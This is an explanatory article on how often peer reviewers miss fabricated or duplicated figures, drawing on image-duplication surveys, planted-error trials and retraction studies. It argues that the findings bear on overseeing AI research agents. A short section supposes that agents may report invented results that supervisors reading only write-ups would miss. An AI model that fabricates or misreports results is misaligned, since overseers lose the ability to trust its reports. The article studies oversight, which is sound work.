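# What peer review's record with fabricated figures implies for overseeing AI-generated research

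## What does peer review check, and why compare it with the oversight of AI research?

In peer review, outside experts assess a manuscript and advise a journal's editor on whether to publish it. These reviewers read the text and study the figures, but they do not normally watch the experiments and seldom open the files that the instruments produced. For decades, some papers that passed peer review have contained fabricated figures, presented as the record of an experiment that nobody did or that gave a different result. Editors, investigators and volunteer readers have since found many of them, leaving a long record of what experts miss when they judge research from the write-up. This record is relevant to overseeing AI research because AI systems have begun to run studies and write them up, and the people responsible for the work may see little besides the write-up.

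### From submission to retraction

When researchers submit a biology paper whose main evidence is a set of protein images, they first vouch for the work. At the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* (JCI), a US medical research journal, every submission starts with a statement that the work is original and accurate. *Data we can trust* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges that publishing depends heavily on trust in authors. The researchers then upload the text and the finished figures, which they have cropped, labelled and arranged. The raw data (uncropped images, instrument files, the measurements behind a graph) stay in the laboratory unless the journal demands them.

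An editor sees the figures next and may reject the paper without asking anyone else. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) says in *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process* that a journal need not send a manuscript to reviewers, or follow their advice if it does. The JCI sends about a quarter of submissions out for review, according to *An open letter to the NIH* (Jackson, Guth and colleagues, 2025).

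Reviewers see the same figures as the editor, but whether they also see raw data depends on the journal. The JCI has required authors to submit the raw images of their protein tests for review since 2012, but integrity checks differ widely between journals, as McNally, Jackson and colleagues (2025) note in *Publishing gold standard science*. At other journals, reviewers who want raw data have to ask for them through the editor. In the survey behind *Journal policies and editors’ opinions on peer review*, 200 of 210 editors said they would support such a request. About one in six of those 200 wanted a compelling reason first, and few editors would make acceptance depend on the authors' answer unless their journal already had a mandatory sharing policy.

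As an editor at the journal *Molecular Brain*, Miyakawa asked for raw data before review when results looked "too beautiful to be true". *No raw data, no science* (Miyakawa, 2020) reports 41 such requests among 180 manuscripts. Authors withdrew 21 of the 41, Miyakawa rejected another 19 because the data were insufficient, and one went on to reviewers. Of the 40 withdrawn or rejected manuscripts, 14 later appeared in other journals. These numbers don't give a rate for science as a whole, because the manuscripts had already aroused suspicion and the same letters asked for exact p-values and statistical corrections, which may have put some authors off.

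The editor decides after the reviewers have reported, usually following a round of revision. Some journals add image screening, a separate check of the figures by trained staff or software. The JCI screens the roughly 10% of papers that it considers acceptable in principle, and its staff inspect the raw protein images by hand. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) ran a year-long trial from March 2023 in which it screened papers after acceptance. Its ethics team asked authors for the original data when a flagged figure needed explaining (Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025, *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy*). ASM has since moved the check to the revision stage, and *FEBS Open Bio*, a life-science journal, now runs image analysis alongside the review of revised manuscripts (*Serving the scientific community*). Where screening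 follows review, the reviewers have already given their advice when someone else examines the figures most closely.

After publication everyone can see the figures. ICMJE holds that researchers should keep their primary data for at least ten years, but this does not give readers access to the data. Miyakawa requested the raw data behind one figure from each of 12 papers that had moved to other journals. Those journals' policies all require or recommend sharing data on request, but ten of the 12 requests got no reply.

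A reader who suspects a figure can write to the editor. Elsevier's guidance for its editors, *Allegations of image duplication or manipulation*, tells them to raise the concern with the authors, request source data where appropriate, and refer serious cases to the authors' institution. An institution can put more pressure on a researcher than a journal can. The US Office of Research Integrity's misconduct rule (2024) covers research with federal health funding and counts raw data and laboratory notebooks as part of the research record. Under that rule, a researcher's refusal to hand over relevant records they claim to have is evidence of misconduct.

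While a case is open, the journal can publish an expression of concern. If the editor concludes that readers cannot rely on the findings, the journal issues a retraction, which publicly withdraws the paper. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, now explicitly lists the use of a paper mill as grounds for retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. A paper mill is a business that sells mass-produced, low-quality or fabricated papers, or authorship on them.

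### Why a conclusion can rest on one image

A western blot is a test for a particular protein. The researcher loads samples side by side into a gel, and an electric current pulls the proteins through it, small ones faster than large ones. The researcher then transfers the proteins to a membrane and adds an antibody that sticks to the target protein. A second antibody, which sticks to the first, carries a label that makes the target visible. The resulting picture shows short bands in parallel lanes. A band's position indicates the protein's size, and the band's strength roughly indicates the amount. Most blots also include a loading control, a band for a protein such as beta-actin that every sample should contain in similar amounts, so that a reader can tell whether the lanes were loaded equally.

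A micrograph is a picture taken through a microscope, often of cells or a thin slice of tissue. It shows a small part of the specimen, and the authors choose which part.

In a paper that asks whether a protein is present, the blot is the evidence, and the text mostly interprets it. A 2006 paper in *Nature* reported that a possible cause of Alzheimer's disease, a specific assembly of the protein amyloid-beta, impairs memory. The paper received more than 2,500 citations, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Detours in the labyrinth of Alzheimer’s disease*. In a comment on Alzforum's *Sylvain Lesné, Who Found Aβ\*56, Accused of Image Manipulation*, a co-author who had supplied one of the antibodies described the paper's major new claim as a particular band on a gel. In the same paper, bands that were supposed to show two different control proteins were exact duplicates of each other.

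*Nature* retracted the paper in July 2024. In *Retraction Note*, Lesné, Koh and colleagues (2024) cite signs of splicing, duplication and the use of an eraser tool, and add that "the data cannot be verified from the records". Six of the eight authors agreed to the retraction; Lesné, the first author, disagreed. Several Alzheimer's researchers told Alzforum that the case for toxic amyloid assemblies rested on plenty of other work, so the damage to the field is easy to overstate. A scientist who had co-authored a later paper with Lesné remarked that without the raw images, a collaborator can hardly check from a PDF whether someone has manipulated a blot. A peer reviewer has the same difficulty when given only the PDF.

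### Honest error, duplication, manipulation, fabrication

A figure can be faulty without being dishonest. The Office of Research Integrity defines fabrication as making up data or results and recording or reporting them. It defines falsification as manipulating materials or equipment, or changing or omitting data, so that the record misrepresents the research. Neither includes honest error. Both definitions depend on what someone did, which is seldom clear from the figure alone.

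Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, looked for image duplication, the use of all or part of the same image to represent different experiments, and found it in 782 papers. They classified these papers by the worst fault visible in the figures. In 29%, it was simple duplication, in which the same panel appeared under two labels, often as a loading control. In 46%, two images overlapped after someone had shifted, rotated or flipped one of them. The remaining 25% contained alterations, such as copied bands or cells within an image, or a rectangular patch that hid part of the image and had a different background from the rest. The researchers thought simple duplication was the most likely to be accidental, because it is easy to insert the wrong file. They thought the other categories were somewhat more likely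 to involve misconduct, because shifting or altering an image takes deliberate effort. They could not establish intent in any given case.

Chaturvedi and colleagues could at least ask authors for an explanation. The most common explanations from ASM's authors were placeholder images left in by mistake and control images deliberately reused across a large experiment. The society screened 2,627 accepted manuscripts and revoked the acceptance of six. That suggests a good deal of carelessness and not much fraud, though this judgement depends partly on the authors' own explanations.

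Image manipulation is a matter of degree, so journals have had to decide which changes to allow. Elsevier's policy, which follows one from the *Journal of Cell Biology*, forbids authors to enhance, obscure, move, remove or introduce any specific feature of an image. They may adjust brightness, contrast or colour balance as long as no information disappears. Bik and colleagues left out of their count unmarked splices between lanes and cosmetic patches on parts of a blot where no band of interest was expected. These alterations do not necessarily misrepresent the data, though some journals would refuse them.

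Full fabrication can be the hardest fault to detect. If a genuine-looking image has a false label and appears nowhere else, a checker has nothing to compare it with. The same is true of an AI-generated figure, which is an image that a generative model made or altered and that an author presents as experimental data. To expose either, a checker may need the provenance record, which consists of the raw data, instrument files, code and logs that show how a result was produced.

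### Four measures of a check

A check can fail by passing a faulty paper or by flagging a sound one. Suppose a journal uses a hypothetical check to screen 1,000 papers, 40 of which contain a faulty figure. That rate is close to the 3.8% of papers in which Bik and colleagues found duplications.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty papers | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Sound papers | 48 | 912 | 960 |
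| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all papers that are faulty, here 40 of 1,000, or 4%. Sensitivity is the share of faulty papers that the check flags, here 30 of 40, or 75%. Specificity is the share of sound papers that the check does not flag, here 912 of 960, or 95%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged papers that are faulty, here 30 of 78, or 38%. Most flagged papers are sound, even though the check is right about 95% of sound papers, because there are so many more sound papers than faulty ones.

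In general, the positive predictive value equals

(sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

The positive predictive value depends heavily on the base rate. If only 4 papers in 1,000 were faulty, the same check would flag 3 of them along with about 50 sound ones, and the positive predictive value would drop to about 6%. Sensitivity is hard to compute because it requires knowing how many papers were faulty. A journal's files do not contain that number, since a faulty paper that nobody noticed looks the same in them as a sound one.

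### AI research agents and their overseers

An AI research agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of a study, such as running experiments, analysing results and writing them up. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) sets a lower threshold, requiring only a single stage of research in which the system, not a person, picks the next action. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) reports five consecutive runs that went from framing a question to a revised paper with no research input from humans. AI reviewers that read only the papers rated them at or near the standard of an academic workshop. The two agent-written papers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) were both rejected. Most of the AI reviews had also rejected them, but the set included no good paper with which to measure the AI reviewers' specificity,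 so they might have recognised weak work or might have rejected any paper.

Scalable oversight covers methods that help limited human supervisors judge AI work that is too plentiful or too difficult to check unaided. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote a 2016 definition about making good use of scarce human oversight in training and a 2022 definition about supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. They expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm people well before the output exceeds what experts can understand. One proposed method is debate, in which AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments instead of the underlying task. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the evidence for debate as primarily theoretical.

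Peer review and the oversight of AI research are worth comparing because in both, a few experts with little time judge a polished report of work they did not see being done. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. Under the definition that Bodkin and colleagues cite, "led" means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the outputs. They point out that a person can do this without understanding the work. Outsiders often lack what they need to check the work. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with released code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces that another researcher would need to reproduce a run.

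The similarity between peer review and the oversight of AI research is a hypothesis, and it is inexact because a supervisor who corrects an agent as it works sees more than a journal reviewer does. If it holds, people who oversee AI research by reading the write-up should miss the same things reviewers miss, and access to records of where the results came from should help both groups more than closer reading would. The comparison would be much weaker if reviewers miss fabricated figures for reasons specific to journals, or if supervisors of AI agents can catch invented results from the report alone.

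## How many faulty figures get past reviewers?

Anyone can re-examine published papers, so they give a lower limit on the number of faulty figures that reviewers have missed. Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist, checked more than 20,000 papers by eye and found duplicated images in 3.8%. This rate alone doesn't show how good reviewers are at catching faulty figures, because they may have received few and missed nearly all of them, or received a great many and stopped most.

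### A search by eye through 20,621 papers

Bik and colleagues found papers by searching for "Western blot", so most were likely to contain the kind of image they wanted to check. The papers came from 40 journals in microbiology and immunology, cancer biology and general biology, and dated from 1995 to 2014. *PLOS ONE* published 8,138 of them, about 40%. They excluded papers that journals had already retracted, or had corrected for the same kind of fault, so the count omits some known cases.

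Bik looked at the blots, micrographs, and photographs of culture plates, plants and animals in each paper's main figures. She also checked the dot plots from flow cytometers, which measure cells one by one. When something looked repeated, she adjusted the colours in Preview, Apple's standard image viewer, and used no forensic software. Casadevall and Fang then examined each suspected case independently, and a paper counted only if all three agreed, which they did for about 90% of the papers Bik had picked out. This rule keeps false alarms low, but any faults that Bik overlooked go uncounted.

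The three agreed that 782 papers contained faulty figures. Leaving out simple duplications reduces the count to 552, or 2.7% of the sample. Altered images appeared in 196 papers, just under 1% of the sample. None of these counts is a rate of fraud, because nobody asked the authors what had happened.

The rate also depends on what counts as a fault. Oksvold reported duplicated images in 24.2% of 120 papers from three cancer journals. Bik and colleagues later found a rate of 6.8% in 427 papers from the same journals. Many of Oksvold's cases were images reused to represent the same experiment, which Bik and colleagues did not consider necessarily wrong.

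The rate varied about 40-fold among journals, from 0.3% at the *Journal of Cell Biology* to 12.4% at the *International Journal of Oncology*. *PLOS ONE*, at 4.3%, was close to the average. The overall rate stayed below 2% until 2002, jumped to 3.6% in 2003 and then remained near or above 4%. By then, image-editing software had become common, and authors increasingly prepared their own figures without a professional photographer. However, older figures often had lower resolution, which may have hidden the same faults and exaggerated the rise.

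Some authors repeatedly published papers with duplicated images. For 559 of the problem papers, Bik and colleagues screened 2,425 other papers by the same first and last authors. They found duplications in 269 of these, or 11.1%, nearly three times the original rate. For 217 of the 559 papers, at least one other paper by the same authors was also faulty. Careless or dishonest habits would produce this pattern, but isolated, random mistakes would not. A reviewer who sees only one manuscript is unlikely to notice such habits. Having more co-authors did not seem to help much, since papers with duplications had about as many authors as papers without them.

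### When a journal asked the authors

*Molecular and Cellular Biology*, a journal of the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), let Bik check its archive and then followed up with the authors. Bik, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis and Correction of Inappropriate Image Duplication*, report that 59 of 960 papers (6.1%) from 2009 to 2016 contained inappropriate duplications. The journal corrected 41 of the 59, retracted five and took no action on 13. The preprint had counted 42 corrections and 12 cases without action, and most press coverage from that summer used those numbers.

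Roger Davis, a former editor of the journal, described the procedure in Retraction Watch's *35,000 papers may need to be retracted for image doctoring* (2018). The team confirmed each anomaly with forensic tools from the Office of Research Integrity, then asked the authors for the original data and compared them with the printed figure. Of the 12 cases that the preprint reported as ending without action, two came from laboratories that had closed and six were older than ASM's six-year limit for investigating allegations. The journal resolved the other four by correspondence.

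Casadevall, a co-author of the study, thought most of the problems were honest mistakes. He told Science Chronicle (*About 35,000 papers may need retraction for doctored images*, 2018) that the conclusions of the corrected papers still held. His view rests partly on the original data and partly on the authors' word. Bik said the team had trusted authors who called a duplication an error. The team reserved retraction for papers with too many errors to correct or with signs of misconduct.

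Reviewers had passed all 59 papers, whatever the authors intended. Most readers had apparently missed the problems too. When the journal published the first two retractions and eight corrections from its check, nobody had flagged any of those ten papers on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research, according to The Scientist.

The journal then screened manuscripts after acceptance but before printing, and within two months found image concerns in 12 of 83 (14.5%). With so few manuscripts, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 24%. The concerns may also include faults such as splices, which Bik had left out of the count of 59. Staff spent an average of 30 minutes on each problem manuscript, compared with six hours on each problem paper already in print.

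### Do journals need to retract 35,000 papers?

From these results Bik and colleagues estimated how many biomedical papers might deserve retraction. PubMed, a large index of biomedical literature, listed 8,778,928 publications for 2009 to 2016. The team multiplied this number by the 3.8% from the 2016 survey and by a retraction rate of 10.6%:

8,778,928 × 0.038 × 0.106 ≈ 35,000

They gave a range of 6,584 to 86,911.

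The 10.6% matches five retractions out of the 47 papers that the journal had corrected or retracted by the time of the preprint. Five out of all 59 papers would be 8.5%. Leaving out the other 12 raises the estimate, since the journal resolved four of them in correspondence and those presumably did not need retraction. Including those four makes the rate five in 51 and the estimate about 33,000. Including all 59 papers lowers the estimate to about 28,000. These differences are small compared with the published range, which is wide because the retraction rate is based on five retractions.

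Applying the 3.8% to everything in PubMed is a bigger problem. That rate came from papers that mention western blots, while PubMed also lists clinical trials, reviews and many other publications with no such images. Bik defended the choice to Retraction Watch by saying that the 40 journals varied widely in impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal. But a varied set of journals doesn't make papers that mention western blots representative of PubMed. The estimate would fall to about 18,000 if only half of PubMed's publications contained such images, and to about 9,000 if only a quarter did. According to Science Chronicle, the team acknowledged that 35,000 might be too high for this reason, but added that it might also be too low because they had not checked graphs, tables or other data.

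The retraction rate also reflects one journal's editorial judgement. A stricter editor might have retracted some of the 41 papers that the journal corrected.

Between several thousand and several tens of thousands of papers with faulty figures seem to have got past reviewers. Even 9,000 would have been about half of all the retractions Retraction Watch had recorded since the 1970s.

### Faults that a search by eye cannot find

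Bik looked for repetition within a single paper, so she would have missed an image also used in another paper or a newly fabricated image that repeated nothing. She did not examine bar charts or line graphs, so she would also have missed invented numbers, whether plotted there or listed in a table. She opened supplementary figures only when the main figures already had a problem.

*High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues, 2025) began as a review of treatments for early brain injury after a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. The team became suspicious because hundreds of compounds had apparently worked in animals while no treatment worked in patients. They checked 608 articles by eye and with software that looks for images reused across papers, and judged 243 (40.0%) problematic, nearly all because of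 their images.

In 133 of these articles, a figure overlapped with one in a different article. Another 102 had overlaps within a single figure, and 39 had overlaps between figures of the same article, with some articles in more than one group. At least 94 of the 239 articles with image problems therefore had no duplication within the article, and the 2016 method would have missed them. Even without them, between 17% and 23% of the 608 articles had the kind of duplication Bik looked for in 2016, so reuse across papers explains only part of the difference from 3.8%.

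Some misuse escapes the software too. If a researcher photographs two separate areas of one tissue slice and presents them as coming from two animals that received different treatments, neither a person nor a program can match the photographs, because they have no area in common. Aquarius and colleagues consider their 40% conservative partly for this reason.

Other recent searches have also found rates well above 3.8%. *Fraudulent studies are undermining the reliability of systematic reviews* (Berrío and Kalliokoski, 2025) raised concerns about 19% of the animal studies of depression that contained images, and found no simple pattern for identifying the problem studies. Aquarius and colleagues cite a rate of 16% for the journal *Toxicology Reports* and more than 25% for a sample from *Bioengineered*.

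These rates should not simply replace the 2016 one. Aquarius and colleagues investigated their field because its results looked implausible. *Bioengineered* is an unusual journal. Its publisher, Taylor & Francis, suspended new submissions in 2025 and said in a *Publisher note* (2025) that a paper mill may have targeted it. The 2016 sample is much broader than any of these, but it ends in 2014 and relies on one person checking images by eye. Together, the studies suggest that the base rate varies greatly between fields and journals, and that 3.8% is probably too low even for papers with western blots.

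### Why a rate in print does not measure reviewers

Suppose that a share q of submitted manuscripts is faulty and that review stops a share s of these. In the terms used for any check, s is the sensitivity of review. For each manuscript submitted, q(1 − s) faulty ones and 1 − q sound ones go on to publication. The faulty share in print is therefore

q(1 − s) ÷ [q(1 − s) + (1 − q)].

Journals also reject manuscripts for reasons unrelated to faulty figures. If those rejections are equally likely for faulty and sound manuscripts, they shrink both groups by the same proportion and don't change the result.

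A printed rate of 3.8% is compatible with very different reviewers, as these rounded numbers for 10,000 submissions show.

| Share of faulty manuscripts stopped (s) | Faulty share of submissions (q) | Faulty manuscripts submitted | Stopped | Printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.8% | 380 | 0 | 380 |
| 50% | 7.3% | 730 | 365 | 365 |
| 90% | 28% | 2,830 | 2,547 | 283 |

The 2016 survey covered only published papers, so it can't show what share of faulty manuscripts reviewers caught. Its 3.8% rate is consistent with reviewers catching none of them or nine in ten. The screening of 83 accepted manuscripts at *Molecular and Cellular Biology* has the same limitation because it took place after peer review. Experiments with planted errors avoid it because the experimenter knows which errors were in the manuscripts reviewers received.

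We can infer a little more from very high rates in print. If reviewers had stopped 90% of the faulty manuscripts on early brain injury, about 87% of submissions in that field must have been faulty for 40% of the published papers to be faulty. That is hard to believe, even in a field that may have attracted paper mills. If reviewers had stopped half, the faulty share of submissions would still have been about 57%. More likely, reviewers in this field missed most of the problems, many of which they could have seen only by comparing the manuscript with other papers.

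Resubmission lets more faulty manuscripts through, because authors can take a rejected manuscript to another journal, as some did after Miyakawa asked them for raw data. If each journal's reviewers independently have a 50% chance of stopping a faulty manuscript, and its authors submit it unchanged to up to three journals, it has only a one-in-eight chance of being kept out of the literature.

### Why one journal had almost none

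The *Journal of Cell Biology* began screening all images in accepted manuscripts in 2002, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2016). Bik and colleagues took the journal's 0.3% rate of papers with faulty figures as a sign that screening works. If its accepted manuscripts were otherwise like those at the average journal, the screeners must have removed or repaired more than 90% of the faulty ones.

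Other explanations are possible. Bik and colleagues suggest that authors may prepare figures more carefully for prestigious journals. Journals with higher impact factors did have somewhat fewer duplications, but the association was weak. They also warn that authors with problematic data might avoid journals that screen rigorously. Papers in some journals may contain fewer images, a difference the survey did not measure. Journals may also differ in which countries their authors work in. In *PLOS ONE*, papers with authors in China had duplications at 1.89 times the expected rate, and papers with authors in Japan at 0.26 times.

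The 0.3% also represents very few papers. Apart from *PLOS ONE*, no journal contributed more than 1,070 papers to the survey, so at most three papers from the *Journal of Cell Biology* can have had duplications. One or two more would have changed its rate noticeably, though not enough to bring it near the average.

*Molecular and Cellular Biology* also screened figures, yet about 4% of its papers still had problems after screening began. Fang told Retraction Watch that the journal's staff had looked for splices and other breaches of its rules on presenting images, but not for the duplications that Bik finds. Screening may therefore explain much of the *Journal of Cell Biology*'s low rate, but only if its staff were looking for duplications. If they were, the journal's reviewers don't deserve credit for the low rate, because they had already approved the manuscripts that the staff then had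 to fix.

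## What do expert reviewers catch, and why do they miss the rest?

The *BMJ*, a general medical journal, planted nine major errors in a paper and sent it to its own reviewers, who found an average of 2.58, or about 29%. Searches of published papers could not measure this detection rate. The planted errors were flaws of method that a careful reader could find in the text, but a fabricated figure may leave no such flaws.

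### Three papers with nine errors each

For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues took three published reports of randomised trials, which assign participants to treatments by chance. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each report. The 607 reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study but had the journal's standard guidance. They received the papers one at a time, four to six months apart. After the first paper, one group attended a day of training, another got a self-teaching package, and a control group had no training.

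*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers across all groups found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of those present. This slight rise may partly reflect who stayed in the study, because reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 of its errors, compared with 2.67 for those who continued.

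In all three papers, reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns its participants. Schroter and colleagues warn editors especially against relying on reviewers to catch errors about a study's context.

Counting errors may be too harsh a test, because a reviewer needs only one fatal flaw to reject a paper. On the second paper, the control group found an average of 2.13 of the nine errors, yet 76% of its reviewers recommended rejection, which was the right verdict. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care, made this objection to an earlier *BMJ* experiment with eight planted errors. Greenhalgh had been one of its unwitting reviewers, and wrote in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that the review had listed three fatal flaws and offered the editors a fuller list, which they never requested.

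Stopping early can't fully explain the missed errors, though. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, yet they found fewer errors than reviewers who recommended it. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed the biased randomisation, which was the easiest major error to find, compared with less than 40% of the others.

Training helped a little. On the second paper, the self-taught group found an average of 3.14 errors, the group with a day's training found 2.96, and the control group found 2.13. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. Six months later the gap in errors found had narrowed, and after adjusting for how each reviewer had done on the first paper, Schroter and colleagues could no longer distinguish it from chance.

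Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, pooled ten randomised trials in *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* and concluded that training may lead to little or no improvement. It found only one trial that measured error detection, in which 418 reviewers found an average of 3.25 of nine errors with training and 2.7 without. This is almost certainly the *BMJ* trial, since the control group's average matches the one for the third paper, and *Keep calm and carry on* gives 418 as the smallest number of reviewers for any of its three papers. The Cochrane review therefore adds no independent evidence on whether training helps reviewers find errors. It does add two trials, covering 421 manuscripts, in which emails reminding reviewers to use reporting checklists made almost no difference to how complete the papers were.

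### Reviews of papers that journals later retracted

The *BMJ* papers were artificial. *The effectiveness of peer review in identifying issues leading to retractions* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead examined reviews of real papers that journals later retracted. The team read 260 first-round reviews of 160 papers from Publons, a service where reviewers can record their work, and compared each paper's reviews with the reasons for its retraction.

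Only 21 of the reviews (8.1%) advised rejection, while 49.2% advised acceptance or minor changes. In 73.8% of the reviews, the reviewer mentioned none of the problems that led to the retraction. About a tenth of the reviews praised the part of the paper that later caused its retraction.

Reviewers noticed about a third of problems with data or results, a group that included duplicated and manipulated images, but only about 11% of plagiarism. These cases provide little evidence about proven fabrication, because only three papers had falsified or fabricated data recorded as a reason for retraction. The coding was also generous when a journal cited "unreliable results" without specifying which, because any doubt a reviewer had raised about the results counted as a detection.

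It would be wrong to conclude that reviewers miss three-quarters of serious problems. Like the surveys of duplicated images, this sample leaves out every manuscript that reviewers successfully stopped. Suppose that reviewers spot the problem in a share d of faulty manuscripts, and that editors reject a share r of the manuscripts in which they spot it. If the other manuscripts all go on to publication, the share of published faulty papers whose problem a reviewer had spotted is

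d(1 − r) ÷ [d(1 − r) + (1 − d)].

Zheng and colleagues observed about 26%. The true share, d, depends on how often editors acted on the warnings.

| Spotted manuscripts that editors rejected (r) | Faulty manuscripts whose problem reviewers spotted (d) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 26% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 80% | 64% |

The same selection explains much of the 8.1%, since manuscripts that reviewers want to reject are seldom published. A second kind of selection works in the opposite direction. Papers are retracted only after someone finds a problem, so the sample leaves out faults that the reviewers and all later readers missed. The sample is also small and voluntary, and for 102 of the 160 papers it contains only one review.

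Whatever the true detection rate, 68 reviews mentioned at least one of the problems, and the journals still published the papers. One reviewer wrote that "some bands in different blots look very similar", and the journal later retracted the paper for image manipulation. A more observant reviewer would not have helped in that case, because the failure was in how the journal handled the review.

### Do some kinds of review let fewer bad papers through?

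Serge Horbach and Willem Halffman asked editors how their journals had conducted peer review since 2000, and compared the answers with the journals' retractions. The journals that replied had published 833,172 articles, of which 670 had been retracted. They told Retraction Watch (*Which kind of peer review is best for catching fraud?*) that retractions were significantly less common at journals that hid authors' names from reviewers and at journals that reviewed a study's plan before data collection. Journals that chose papers for their novelty or expected impact had more retractions.

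These are correlations, and retraction counts are hard to interpret. As Horbach and Halffman pointed out, a retraction is a sign both of trouble and of a journal's willingness to deal with it. Journals that hosted readers' comments had more retractions, particularly for falsification and for problems with images or data. Their reviewers may have been no worse than those at other journals, and the comments may have exposed more faults.

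The study's evidence on plagiarism scanners is easier to interpret, because it compares the same journals before and after they adopted the software. The journals retracted 11 of 70,097 earlier articles for plagiarism or duplication, but only one of 41,043 later ones. The later articles have had less time to be retracted, but that should also have lowered the rate of retractions for other reasons, which instead rose slightly, from 3.9 to 4.4 per 10,000 articles. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the software did well at one of the tasks Zheng and colleagues found reviewers did worst.

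### Time, people and trust

Reviewers miss things partly for practical reasons. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that trained reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent an average of 117 minutes on a paper and untrained reviewers 109. In that time, a reviewer has to follow the argument, judge the methods and statistics, look at the figures, and write a report. More time might not help much without a clearer task. All three groups in the trial spent less time on the third paper than on the earlier ones and found slightly more errors, but this is weak evidence because the papers differed.

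Editors also have a limited supply of suitable reviewers. Zheng and colleagues note that the volume of submissions can push editors towards people whose expertise doesn't quite fit. In their sample, reviewers were more likely to spot the problem later identified in a manuscript if it resembled others they had reviewed. Those who spotted a problem also had more experience, with an average of 6.1 years of reviewing, compared with 4.4 years for those who did not.

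Adding reviewers helps less than it would if they caught errors independently, because they tend to notice the same ones. Three reviewers who each had an independent 29% chance of catching any given error would together catch 64% of the errors. In the *BMJ* trial, though, reviewers tended to notice biased randomisation, and a third reviewer who notices it tells the editor nothing new.

Reviewers also generally assume that authors did what they describe. Horbach and Halffman told Retraction Watch that people disagree about whether peer review should detect fraud, and that some argue it wasn't designed to. Zheng and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,491 sets of reviewer comments in ecology and behavioural medicine, only 2% of which included an accusation of questionable research practices. Perhaps few of the manuscripts deserved one, or reviewers rarely suspected anything or were reluctant to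 say so.

The *BMJ* trial also suggests that trust affects how hard reviewers look. Some reviewers searched the literature and discovered that the test papers came from published articles. Schroter and colleagues report that some of them then assumed the papers must be good, while others realised the papers contained deliberate errors and looked harder for them.

A reviewer who suspects fabrication may still have nothing to check the figures against. In a comment beneath the Retraction Watch interview, a scientist who reviews about 50 manuscripts a year described asking editors for primary data to detect fabrication. Some editors agreed, but others refused and wrote that nobody had asked before.

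### Rare things are easy to miss

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later studies found the effect in other tasks, including baggage screening. The Boston radio station WBUR (2011) reported one of Wolfe's examples, in which a typical searcher misses about four of 20 weapons when half of the bags contain one, but eight or nine when the same 20 weapons are spread over 1,000 bags.

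Expertise does not remove the effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists, spread over nine months so that only about 1% of cases had cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% in the session. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists in the session, so those seven were visible enough to detect.

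| Search | Targets common | Missed | Targets rare | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory displays | 50% | 7% | 1% | 30% |
| X-rays of bags | 50% | about 20% | 2% | 40–45% |
| Mammograms | 50% | 12% | about 1% | 30% |
| Illegal items in a game | above 1% | 8% | below 0.15% | 73% |

The last row comes from the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. It compares different items within one game, so some of the gap may exist because the rarest items are harder to recognise.

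When targets are rare, searchers tend to give up sooner and dismiss ambiguous objects more readily. An early objection was that searchers see the target but answer too quickly, since they catch their mistakes when they can correct their last response. Hasty answers seem less likely to explain the mammogram result, because the radiologists were writing clinical reports in their usual way. However, the two readings also differed in setting, and the radiologists knew the second was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real.

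None of these people were reviewing manuscripts, so applying the effect to peer review is an inference. If 4% of manuscripts contain a duplicated image, a reviewer who handles ten manuscripts a year will receive one about every two and a half years, and may never learn that it was faulty. Searchers do badly under conditions like these. But most reviewers aren't searching for duplicated images, so the effect may matter more for the staff who screen figures all day.

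Rarity also can't explain much of the *BMJ* result. Each test paper contained nine major errors, and by the third paper the reviewers had already seen two others with as many. They still found only a third of the errors.

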